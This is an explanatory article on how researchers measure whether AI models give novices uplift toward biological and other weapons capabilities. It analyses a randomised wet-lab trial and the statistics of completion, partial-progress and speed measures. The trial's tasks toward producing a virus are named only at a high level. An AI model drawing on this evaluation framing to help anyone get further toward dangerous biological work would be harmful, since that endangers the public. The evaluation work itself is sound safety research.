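# Measuring partial progress and learning speed as early signals of dangerous capability uplift

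## What uplift is and how it is tested

In AI safety research, uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than a similar person can do with other resources, usually the internet alone. Researchers are mostly interested in novices (people with little or no training in a field) and in tasks that could lead to serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The AI systems are mainly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

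Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which governments can control. Biological threats start from things that are abundant in nature, so the skill to carry out complex procedures is one of the main remaining barriers, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The worry is that if an AI system can replace some of that skill, more people can do harm. Some biologists doubt that the barrier was ever high. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience as a defence.

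*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists several public commitments developers have made on uplift. OpenAI, for instance, has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and some companies tie their safeguards to thresholds of this sort. Governments are also spending money on this risk. In October 2026 the UK announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

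The word "counterfactual" in OpenAI's commitment is important because a chatbot that recites a textbook correctly adds little for someone who already has the textbook. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, uses the image of a ladder. A state laboratory starts with most of the rungs in place and a novice with few, so the same model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all. Uplift is therefore always relative to a particular kind of person, task and set of alternatives.

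Not all researchers use the word "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it implies an improvement, when access to AI may change nothing or make people perform worse. The neutral term is "treatment effect". Uplift as defined above can also be zero or negative.

### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from testing the model without a user. Many of these tests are sets of short questions, but *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes longer ones built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In one, the model must write full instructions for genetically engineering a petunia, and a second language model grades the answer from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by experts. The automatic grading is a weak point, because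 when human experts reviewed a small sample of answers it had passed as feasible, they marked down more than 70 per cent. Pencharz and colleagues also leave open whether good scores predict useful help in the laboratory, since laboratory work involves trial and error and a written answer does not. They call the human uplift study, which compares people with AI to people with only the internet, the "gold standard", and offer their own tests as a stand-in quick enough to run on every new model.

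Studies of people planning or writing with AI include the user but don't test whether the user can carry out the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) includes one in which non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used the leading models as for a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute describes a ten-point rubric for feasibility, on which a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing, and it checked the rubric by trying some AI-generated protocols in a laboratory. The effect is large, but the report omits the number of participants, the success rate in each group, and how people were assigned to groups, all of which an outsider would need in order to judge it. CSIS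 also notes that the finding "substantiated protocol writing, not production".

Two studies from 2026 show why uplift tests should include human users and a comparison group. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so testing only the models would have overstated how much these users gained. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) described a larger study at Amazon, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans in four weapons domains. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had AI help, and nobody carried out any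 of the plans. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the domain, but the team found material uplift over the internet only in the radiological domain.

Hands-on trials, in which people do the physical work, are the closest to the real concern, but they are slow, expensive and the least common kind of test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe earlier hands-on trials as rare, and as short or limited to ten people or fewer. Their own eight-week laboratory trial had 153 participants.

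The UK AI Security Institute has also run hands-on studies, which its 2025 report describes in two sentences. According to the report, novices with access to a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The first finding comes with no comparison group, so it shows that success is possible but not whether the model provided uplift. The second doesn't establish that heavier use caused success. Persistent or able people may both consult the model more and do better work, and would have done better even without it. Progress can also lead to more use, because people who are making headway find new questions to ask and those who give up early stop asking. If people instead ask most when they are stuck, the association would understate the help. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern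 on the one task with enough successes to analyze, and heavier use did not significantly predict success. Their odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is too wide to contradict the Institute's finding or give it real support.

### What a randomised trial adds

Researchers deal with this problem by assigning AI access at random, which makes persistence, talent and prior knowledge roughly equal across the groups. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to access. The groups are called arms, and an uplift trial usually has an internet arm and an AI arm. People in the AI arm normally have the internet too. Participants still choose how much they use the AI, so the Institute's finding about heavier users would remain an association even in a perfectly randomised trial. To test the effect of heavier use,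 researchers would have to randomise something that changes how much people use the AI, such as training or a quota of questions.

The make-up of the arms decides what a trial can show. Gupta and colleagues had three groups: one planned with AI from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Improvement on the second day could reflect the AI, or simply a second look at one's own plan, and no group revised without AI to tell the two apart. (The team did guard against this in part, by requiring gains in the other comparison too before it would declare material uplift.)

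Keeping the arms separate is harder than in a drug trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that members of an internet-only arm can open a chatbot at home. Any such leak tends to shrink the measured difference. AI models also change. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that current models no longer made several of the serious mistakes that models had made in the mid-2025 trial, so a result applies to the models tested and soon goes out of date. Such trials increasingly inform decisions about AI, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about methodological problems like these.

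An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures, and the primary endpoint is the one that researchers choose in advance as the main test. They pre-register it by filing a dated plan that names the endpoints and the analysis before they collect data. If a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the AI affects none of them, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. A team with no plan on file could present that false alarm as its finding.

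### Reading the numbers

In an invented trial with 100 people in each arm, 20 succeed in the internet arm and 40 in the AI arm. The risk ratio is the AI arm's success rate divided by the internet arm's, 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. ("Risk" is a term from medicine and here means only the probability of succeeding.) The odds ratio for the same results compares successes per failure, which are 40/60 = 0.67 in the AI arm and 20/80 = 0.25 in the internet arm. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.67.

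The two ratios nearly agree when success is rare and drift apart as it becomes common. This is what an odds ratio of 4.7, the Institute's figure, would amount to at four invented success rates:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54.0% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the odds ratio as "almost five times more likely", which would be about right only if hardly anyone in the internet group wrote a feasible protocol. Nobody can convert the odds ratio into a ratio of probabilities without that group's success rate.

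Vaccaro and colleagues propose a single uplift ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. When performance is a success rate, this is the risk ratio. The ratio becomes infinite if nobody succeeds unaided, which they would treat as a sign of a new capability that warrants the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, this can happen by chance. If 5 per cent of novices could succeed with the internet alone, a group of 20 would have no successes about 36 per cent of the time.

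A ratio from one trial is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise it is. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. For the invented trial above, the interval around the risk ratio of 2 runs from about 1.3 to 3.2. With 20 people per arm and the same success rates (4 against 8), it runs from about 0.7 to 5.6. That range includes 1, the value for no difference, so the smaller trial cannot rule out either no effect from the AI or a large one.

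Unlike a confidence interval, a credible interval gives the probability that the true value lies within a particular range, but it requires an extra assumption. The analyst states beforehand how plausible each possible value is, then updates on the data. If 4 of 20 people succeed, and the analyst began by treating every success rate as equally plausible, the 95 per cent credible interval runs from about 8 to 42 per cent. Given that starting assumption, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate lies in that range.

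Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, and researchers use the conventional test, which wrongly finds an effect 5 per cent of the time when there is none. The power is about 87 per cent with 100 people per arm but about 28 per cent with 20, so a finding of "no significant difference" in the smaller trial would be very weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

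Researchers disagree about how to balance false alarms against misses. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that in this field a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so they want at least 95 per cent power and lenient corrections for testing many outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends cutting the false-alarm rate for new claims to 0.5 per cent. In the invented trial with 100 people per arm, that stricter rule alone would lower the power from 87 to about 61 per cent. For early warning, the approach of Vaccaro and colleagues seems better, though it would produce more alarms that later trials fail to confirm. Gupta and colleagues used a strict correction and required gains in two separate comparisons, so their finding of material uplift in one domain is hard to dismiss, but the lack of such a finding in the other three is less reassuring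 than it looks.

Uplift is harder to detect when success is rare. If AI doubles the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the trial with 100 people per arm has about a 27 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Reaching the 95 per cent power that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for would take roughly 720 people per arm, and few laboratories could host that many.

A trial can record more than success and failure. Pencharz and colleagues also award partial credit when they grade models, because two protocols that lack the same critical component might each score 2 out of 10, even if one would have scored 3 and the other 8 with that component. Similarly, two novices might both run out of time, one while still choosing equipment and the other on the second-to-last step. The second novice might also have needed fewer attempts to master each new technique, but a count of finishers would record both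 as failures. CSIS also recommends that evaluations of dangerous capability measure changes in speed and required expertise, among other things, and a count of finishers captures neither very well. A trial could measure who finishes, how far people get, or how fast they learn.

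## One laboratory trial scored three ways

Hong and colleagues recorded all three measures for the same people in their eight-week laboratory trial, so it offers the best comparison of them. Slightly fewer people finished the main tasks with AI than without it, but AI users got past more of the intermediate steps and finished one task about six days sooner. These positive results are weaker than they first look, and a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the trial found no effect.

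### How the trial worked

Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 adults from the Boston area through universities, social media and community events, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The recruits were not typical of the public, as about four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning scored about 115 on average, compared with a general average of 100.

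Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet arm and 77 to the AI arm. People in the internet arm could use search engines, videos, textbooks and forums, but they could not post questions or message anyone, and Active Site blocked all the AI tools it knew of. People in the AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four people in the internet arm later admitted to using AI during the study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

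The models at the start included OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together, these tasks model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They could try as often as they liked and work on several tasks at once. Unlike a real attacker, they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

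Participants inevitably knew which arm they were in, but the people who scored their work did not. Each participant labelled samples with a secret code, and two couriers mixed the samples from both arms before passing them on. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so it could not have picked the new mark to favour one arm.

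### Who finished

The primary endpoint was finishing all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. With two more finishers, the AI arm would have had the higher completion rate.

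The team had also planned to compare the arms on individual tasks. For most tasks, it had set a milestone that was meant to be easier to reach than full success.

| Task | Finished: internet | Finished: AI | Risk ratio for finishing (95% interval) | Passed milestone: internet | Passed milestone: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 64% | 75% |
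| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 24% | 29% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 13% | 13% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 9% | 18% |

On four of the five tasks, more participants finished with AI than without it, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059. That is the probability of a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which could also detect harm, would roughly double the P value.

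The gap in virus production partly reflects the gap in cell culture, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Among those who did, about 26 per cent of AI users and 21 per cent of internet users went on to produce the virus. Restricting the comparison to this group means it is no longer randomised, but it suggests that about half of the apparent advantage came from the earlier task.

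The cell culture result becomes statistically significant if the analysis covers only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this "per-protocol" group, 51 of 64 AI users succeeded (79.7 per cent), compared with 40 of 64 internet users (62.5 per cent), a risk ratio of 1.28 with a P value of 0.025. The team had planned this as a supporting analysis. Its weakness is that participants chose whether to keep attending, so the two groups may no longer be alike. The comparison would be skewed if, for example, AI kept some struggling participants going or led others to give up. Almost equal numbers dropped out of each arm, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the same kinds of people dropped out.

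With so few successes on the harder tasks, the team also combined the results of all five in one statistical model. The model allows for differences in ability between participants, and it uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. It gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. (It is a coincidence that the upper limit matches the one for the primary endpoint.)

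The team designed this pooled analysis post hoc, after seeing the results, which can lead researchers to favor the analysis that looks best, even unintentionally. The team compared four models, chose one based on how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to, and reported that the others gave similar pooled estimates. The choice of model is therefore a small concern. A larger one is that five tasks provide little evidence for estimating the effect on a "typical" sixth task.

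### How far people got

More AI users passed the milestone in three of the four tasks that the team compared, again without a significant difference in any task. The milestones were pre-registered, so the team could not have chosen them to suit the results, but they were weak measures of partial progress. Most came late in the task, so a participant who had done half the work scored the same as one who had never begun. In virus production, only 10 AI users passed the milestone while 14 met the standard for success, probably because the two measured different things and the team had lowered only the standard for success.

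The team therefore divided the last four tasks into 22 ordered steps and recorded the furthest step that each person reached. At every step except the final one of molecular cloning, or 21 of the 22, a larger share of the AI arm had got that far. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17 and does not explain the difference.) The team then fitted a model of ordinal progress to each task, and the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81 to 96 per cent.

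The 22 steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to the later steps. Treating the steps as separate coin tosses would put the chance of at least 21 heads at about 5 in a million, which is far too low. Treating each task as a single toss is more accurate and gives a 1 in 16 chance of four heads. Even that is too low, because the same people attempted all four tasks and nobody could start virus production without succeeding at cell culture.

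Some of the steps also required very little. Four of the 22 were participants' own reports that they had started a task, and three more were requests for materials, which counted even if the materials were wrong. An AI system could get people through all seven just by making them more willing to begin. In molecular cloning, AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the internet arm. The standard for "correct" was also loose. When Rodriguez and colleagues recoded this step in 2026, many of the AI users who had passed it no longer did.

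Hong and colleagues describe the step results as exploratory, so they are better treated as a reason to run another test than as a finding. They could still matter, because many participants never got past choosing an approach and identifying materials, and help with that early work might let more people finish if they had longer than eight weeks. The trial ended at eight weeks, so it could not test this.

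### How long it took

AI users finished cell culture about six days sooner on average (confidence interval 1 to 11 days, P = 0.02). They also needed fewer attempts, with a median of three compared with four. The same comparison of average times showed no clear difference for the other tasks or for the core sequence as a whole.

The six days reflect how many people finished as well as how quickly they worked. The team kept people who never finished in the analysis by counting them as taking the full 53 days of the comparison. An arm with more finishers will therefore have a shorter average time, even if its finishers were no quicker. Participants also divided their hours among several tasks, so a person could finish cell culture early by neglecting cloning. The team treats the figure as a rough guide to how efficiently people managed their work overall.

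In micropipetting, the conclusion about speed can depend on the statistical test. The median AI user succeeded after about two days and the median internet user after about three. This difference was significant in a test that compares the whole pattern of finishing times (P = 0.016) but not in a comparison of average times (P = 0.36). AI users made a median of five attempts and internet users eight, which might mean that AI users learned faster, but the team had not listed micropipetting among its planned time comparisons.

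The team specified five time comparisons in advance, one for the core sequence and one for each of the four later tasks, but labelled them exploratory. Because the cell culture comparison was planned, its result is more credible than the step analysis or the pooled estimate, though it was the only positive result of the five.

### Forecasts and statistical power

The results surprised many experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

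| Group | Median forecast, internet | Median forecast, AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the true completion rates, but they expected AI to raise the completion rate by only about a third, the smallest proportional gain any group predicted. The forecasters as a whole expected the rate to more than double. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups are uncertain.

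How badly the forecasters did depends on whether uplift is expressed as a difference or a ratio. Their median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which the trial almost rules out. Its confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet arm to 7 in favour of the AI arm. The same forecasts imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gave good evidence that few novices could finish in eight weeks, with or without AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI multiplies the number who can.

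After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey. It asked for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of AI users and 5 per cent of internet users succeeded, the median rose to 0.7 per cent. Both surveys linked views about risk to the number of participants who finished, the measure this trial could estimate least precisely.

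Like the forecasters, the team overestimated completion rates when it planned the trial. It assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would finish with the internet and 40.4 per cent with AI, in which case 75 people per arm would give 90 per cent power. Using the internet arm's actual success rates, it later calculated that the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence and 73 per cent power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would have meant about 12 per cent of AI users finishing instead of 6.6, and the trial would have missed an improvement of that size about two times in three.

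The planners were also wrong about where AI would help. They expected a large gain in molecular cloning, from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent, and a small one in cell culture, from 53 to 58 per cent. Cell culture had the clearest gain, and cloning was the only task that fewer participants finished with AI than without it. The models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for cloning, even though the task involves much planning on a computer, which seems well suited to a language model.

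Planning of this kind is still hard for newer models. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), a benchmark of cloning design, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 30.6 per cent overall. The benchmark requires complete plans, while the trial used a simplified task, so the score doesn't predict how novices would do in a repeat of the trial.

### How participants used the AI

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). Neither the amount of use nor the number of images uploaded to the models significantly predicted success at cell culture, though a few good answers early on may help more than hundreds of later ones. Scores on the reasoning test were a better predictor. The odds of success were nearly twice as high for each additional standard deviation (about 15 points).

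Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while internet users became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues attribute the AI users' disappointment to the models' limits, since the two arms reported similar effort and frustration. That seems plausible, especially given the bad advice on cloning, but opinions are a poor measure of uplift. AI users could not know how they would have done without AI, and their opinion of it fell while more of them were succeeding at cell culture.

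### A small benefit or none

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase completion but gave a "modest performance benefit". Active Site likewise reports "a positive trend". It argues that it is better to look for an effect in individual tasks and steps, because many more people succeed at them and one or two lucky participants can't change the result much. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, calls the results uncertain but "directionally consistent". However, it describes the 1.4-fold estimate as progress through steps, when the estimate is about finishing tasks. Treating it as a separate sign of partial progress would count the same completion data twice.

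The trial can also be read as a null result. The primary endpoint showed no benefit, and neither did any planned comparison of completion that included all participants. The only significant results were for cell culture and one unplanned test of micropipetting, and the team did not correct for running many tests. A strict correction multiplies each P value by the number of comparisons in its family. For cell culture, this raises the per-protocol value from 0.025 to 0.10 (four tasks) and the time value from 0.02 to 0.10 (five comparisons), so neither would be significant. The team replies that a correction would be too cautious because each task tests a distinct skill. This is a fair defence of a claim about cell culture alone, but a weaker defence of using cell culture, the best of several results, as evidence that AI helps with laboratory work in general.

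But a trial can find no significant effect even when the models helped, and people who favor the null reading often conclude that they didn't. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier, while others said the models were not yet good enough. Both explanations assume that the models failed to help, which the trial had not established.

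The data support a small benefit from AI in cell culture somewhat better than no benefit. Completion, attempts and time all favour AI, but these measures are not independent because they come from the same people doing the same task. For the other tasks, a modest benefit and no benefit fit the data about equally well. A very large effect on completion is unlikely for these models and these users.

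Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, gives a reason to be cautious about even that last conclusion in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a trial measures the model and its users together, and many people are slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, two in five AI users in the trial never uploaded an image. Righetti thinks the trial is still very informative because it established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, since four new frontier models came out during this one.

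Repeat trials that count only finishers will need to be much larger. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7 per cent of AI users to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat. If the internet arm stayed at 6.6 per cent, a 2030 trial of the same size as the 2025 one would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference between the arms.

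## Finishing a task and getting further in it

Trials that count how many people finish a task need many participants, because few novices finish. Measuring how far each person gets can considerably reduce the number of participants needed, since most people make some progress. But there are good reasons to count finishers, and a score for partial progress can mislead in ways that a count of finishers cannot.

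### Why count finishers

Binary completion records only whether a participant finished the task to standard. This is close to what people worry about, because harm usually requires a finished product, and someone who has completed nine of the ten steps towards a weapon does not have a weapon. Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks as its main measure because a person who fails any one of them cannot build a virus.

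A finished product is also fairly easy to check. In Active Site's trial, laboratory instruments measured the samples that participants handed in, so nobody had to judge whether one person's half-finished work was better than another's.

Counting finishers also leaves researchers little room to choose a measure that suits them. A task with ten steps has ten possible pass marks and several ways of combining the steps into one score, and a team could pick among these after seeing the results. Completion is the obvious pass mark, but researchers still have to define it. Hong and colleagues revised their definition for virus production after the trial, while still blind to who had used AI.

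Finishing a task in a trial does not show that a person could cause harm, because the laboratory trial left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. The completion rate is therefore an indirect measure of the ability to cause harm, and a count of completed steps is even less direct.

### The price of all-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has ten steps, a person succeeds at each with probability p, and anyone who fails a step cannot go on. If the steps are independent, the probability of finishing is p¹⁰. Raising p from 70 to 80 per cent nearly quadruples the share of people who finish, from 2.8 to 10.7 per cent. Finishing is still rare, though, and rare outcomes are hard to compare.

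The usual formula for the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms, 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power. In the internet arm of the laboratory trial, 6.6 per cent of people finished the core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need about 320 people per arm, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. Detecting a doubling from 30 to 60 per cent would take only about 40 per arm, because the gap between the arms would be 30 percentage points instead of 6.6.

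Counting finishers requires a far larger trial if AI helps at only one step. If AI raises the success rate from 70 to 80 per cent at just one of the ten steps, completion goes from 2.8 to 3.2 per cent. A trial that counts finishers would need about 28,000 people per arm to detect this improvement, while a trial of that step alone would need about 290.

Even when AI helps equally at every step, counting finishers wastes information. In the ten-step example, the average person attempts 3.2 steps in the internet arm and 4.5 in the AI arm before failing or finishing, and each attempt is evidence about whether AI helps. A trial that used all the attempts would need about 80 people per arm, compared with about 155 for one that counted only finishers. (This assumes that the analyst is right to treat the effect as the same at every step.)

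Real steps are not independent. Active Site describes the completion rate as the product of the success rates for the separate tasks, which would be true only if people who succeeded at one task were no more likely than others to succeed at the next. In the internet arm, 14 of the 76 participants succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production, which required success at cell culture first. If these two results were unrelated, one or two people would have finished all three core tasks, but five did. In the AI arm, the same calculation predicts about two finishers, and there were four. The numbers are small, but able and persistent people probably do tend to succeed at several tasks. Completion rates therefore fall less steeply than p¹⁰, and improvements at each step compound less.

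Active Site argues for looking at individual tasks and steps because their success rates are closer to 50 per cent. Only cell culture, of the five complete tasks, fits that description well. For the three hardest tasks, the argument applies mainly to the early steps.

### The same argument about AI models

Researchers who test AI models without users have had a similar argument about scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of score could produce these jumps. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct. As a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent, its score rises from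 about 3 to 11 to 35 per cent. The improvement looks sudden only because nearly correct answers get no credit.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this argument as the main challenge to claims of sudden new abilities. The argument is narrower than people sometimes assume. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, Schaeffer and colleagues objected to calling an ability unpredictable when a different score would have made it predictable, but not to all-or-nothing scores themselves.

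Later work found that finer scoring removes some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marking on two multiple-choice exams with the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still improved abruptly once the model's training error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained to add numbers, whose scores fell into two separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that continuous measures smooth only some of the jumps.

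These studies are about models rather than novices, but compounding applies to both. A trial that counts only the people who finish could show almost no change for several generations of models and then a steep rise, even if people had been getting steadily further. Measuring partial progress would give earlier warning in that case, but not if a new model suddenly fixed the one mistake that had been stopping everybody.

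### The proportional odds model

Hong and colleagues analysed their participants' furthest steps with the most common model of ordinal progress, the proportional odds model. It uses the order of the steps without assuming equal distances between them:

logit P(Y ≥ k) = aₖ + b·AI

Y is the furthest step a person reached, and P(Y ≥ k) is the probability of reaching at least step k. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. "AI" is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for people in the internet arm. The term aₖ sets how hard step k is to reach with the internet alone, and can vary by step. The term b is the effect of AI, which is the same for every step. Raising e to the power b gives the common odds ratio, the factor by which AI multiplies the odds of reaching each step.

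In an invented task with three stages, 80 per cent of internet users reach the early stage, 50 per cent reach the middle stage and 6 per cent finish. If the common odds ratio is 2, the model implies the following results for AI users. The last column gives the number of people a trial would need in each arm if it scored only that stage, with 80 per cent power and a two-sided 5 per cent test.

| Stage | Internet: share reaching it (odds) | AI: share reaching it (odds) | People needed per arm |
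|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% (4.00) | 89% (8.00) | about 260 |
| Middle | 50% (1.00) | 67% (2.00) | about 135 |
| Finished | 6% (0.064) | 11% (0.128) | about 435 |

The same odds ratio produces a gain of 9 percentage points at the early stage, 17 at the middle stage and 5 at the end. An analysis that uses all three stages would need about 115 people per arm, roughly a quarter of the number needed to compare only how many people finish. Comparing only how many people reach the middle stage would take only slightly more than 115 per arm, so most of the reduction comes from having a pass mark that about half of people reach.

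Researchers rarely know in advance where that halfway point will be, and with the ordinal analysis they don't have to guess. In cloning, for instance, Hong and colleagues' forecast for the internet arm suggested that completion would be an almost ideal pass mark, but only 18 per cent of people finished.

### When one number is not enough

A single odds ratio describes the results badly when AI helps at some stages and not at others. Suppose that, in the same invented task, AI doubles the odds of passing the early stage and has no effect on anything afterwards. The share reaching that stage rises from 80 to 89 per cent (an odds ratio of 2), the share reaching the middle stage from 50 to 56 per cent (1.25), and the share finishing from 6 to 6.7 per cent (1.12). The proportional odds model would average these ratios into one figure that is too low for the start of the task and too high for the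 end, which is the stage that matters to anyone worried about finished weapons.

The effects can also point in opposite directions. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* (Long, Wiegers and colleagues, 2025) discusses RESCUEicp, a trial of skull surgery for severe brain injury. The common odds ratio significantly favoured surgery, but there were signs that surgery left more patients in a vegetative state or with severe disability, and surgical patients were less likely to make a good recovery. Long and colleagues call the common odds ratio a serious oversimplification in this case.

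Cloning in the laboratory trial may be a mild example of the same thing. The odds of passing the milestone were 1.29 times as high with AI as without it, but the odds of finishing were 0.82 times as high. Only 22 AI users and 18 internet users passed the milestone, so chance could easily explain the difference between these ratios. Still, a common odds ratio above 1 for cloning would wrongly suggest that AI users had higher odds of finishing.

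Long and colleagues show that it is a mistake to respond to this problem, as some researchers do, by testing whether the odds ratios are equal and switching to another analysis if they are not. If AI has no effect at all, the odds ratio is 1 at every step, so the model's assumption holds and its test for an effect gives false alarms at the intended rate. In their simulation, choosing the analysis by a preliminary test raised that rate from 5 to 8 per cent. When the odds ratios differ, the test loses power and the average becomes less meaningful. In one of their examples, benefits and harms cancel exactly, and the test is no more likely to find an effect than if there were none. They recommend choosing the test in advance, then reporting how many people ended in each category and plotting the odds ratio at every possible pass mark.

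### Estimating the effect at each step

A continuation-ratio model locates the effect more directly. It estimates the chance of passing a step among the people who got as far as attempting it:

logit P(Y ≥ k | Y ≥ k − 1) = cₖ + dₖ·AI

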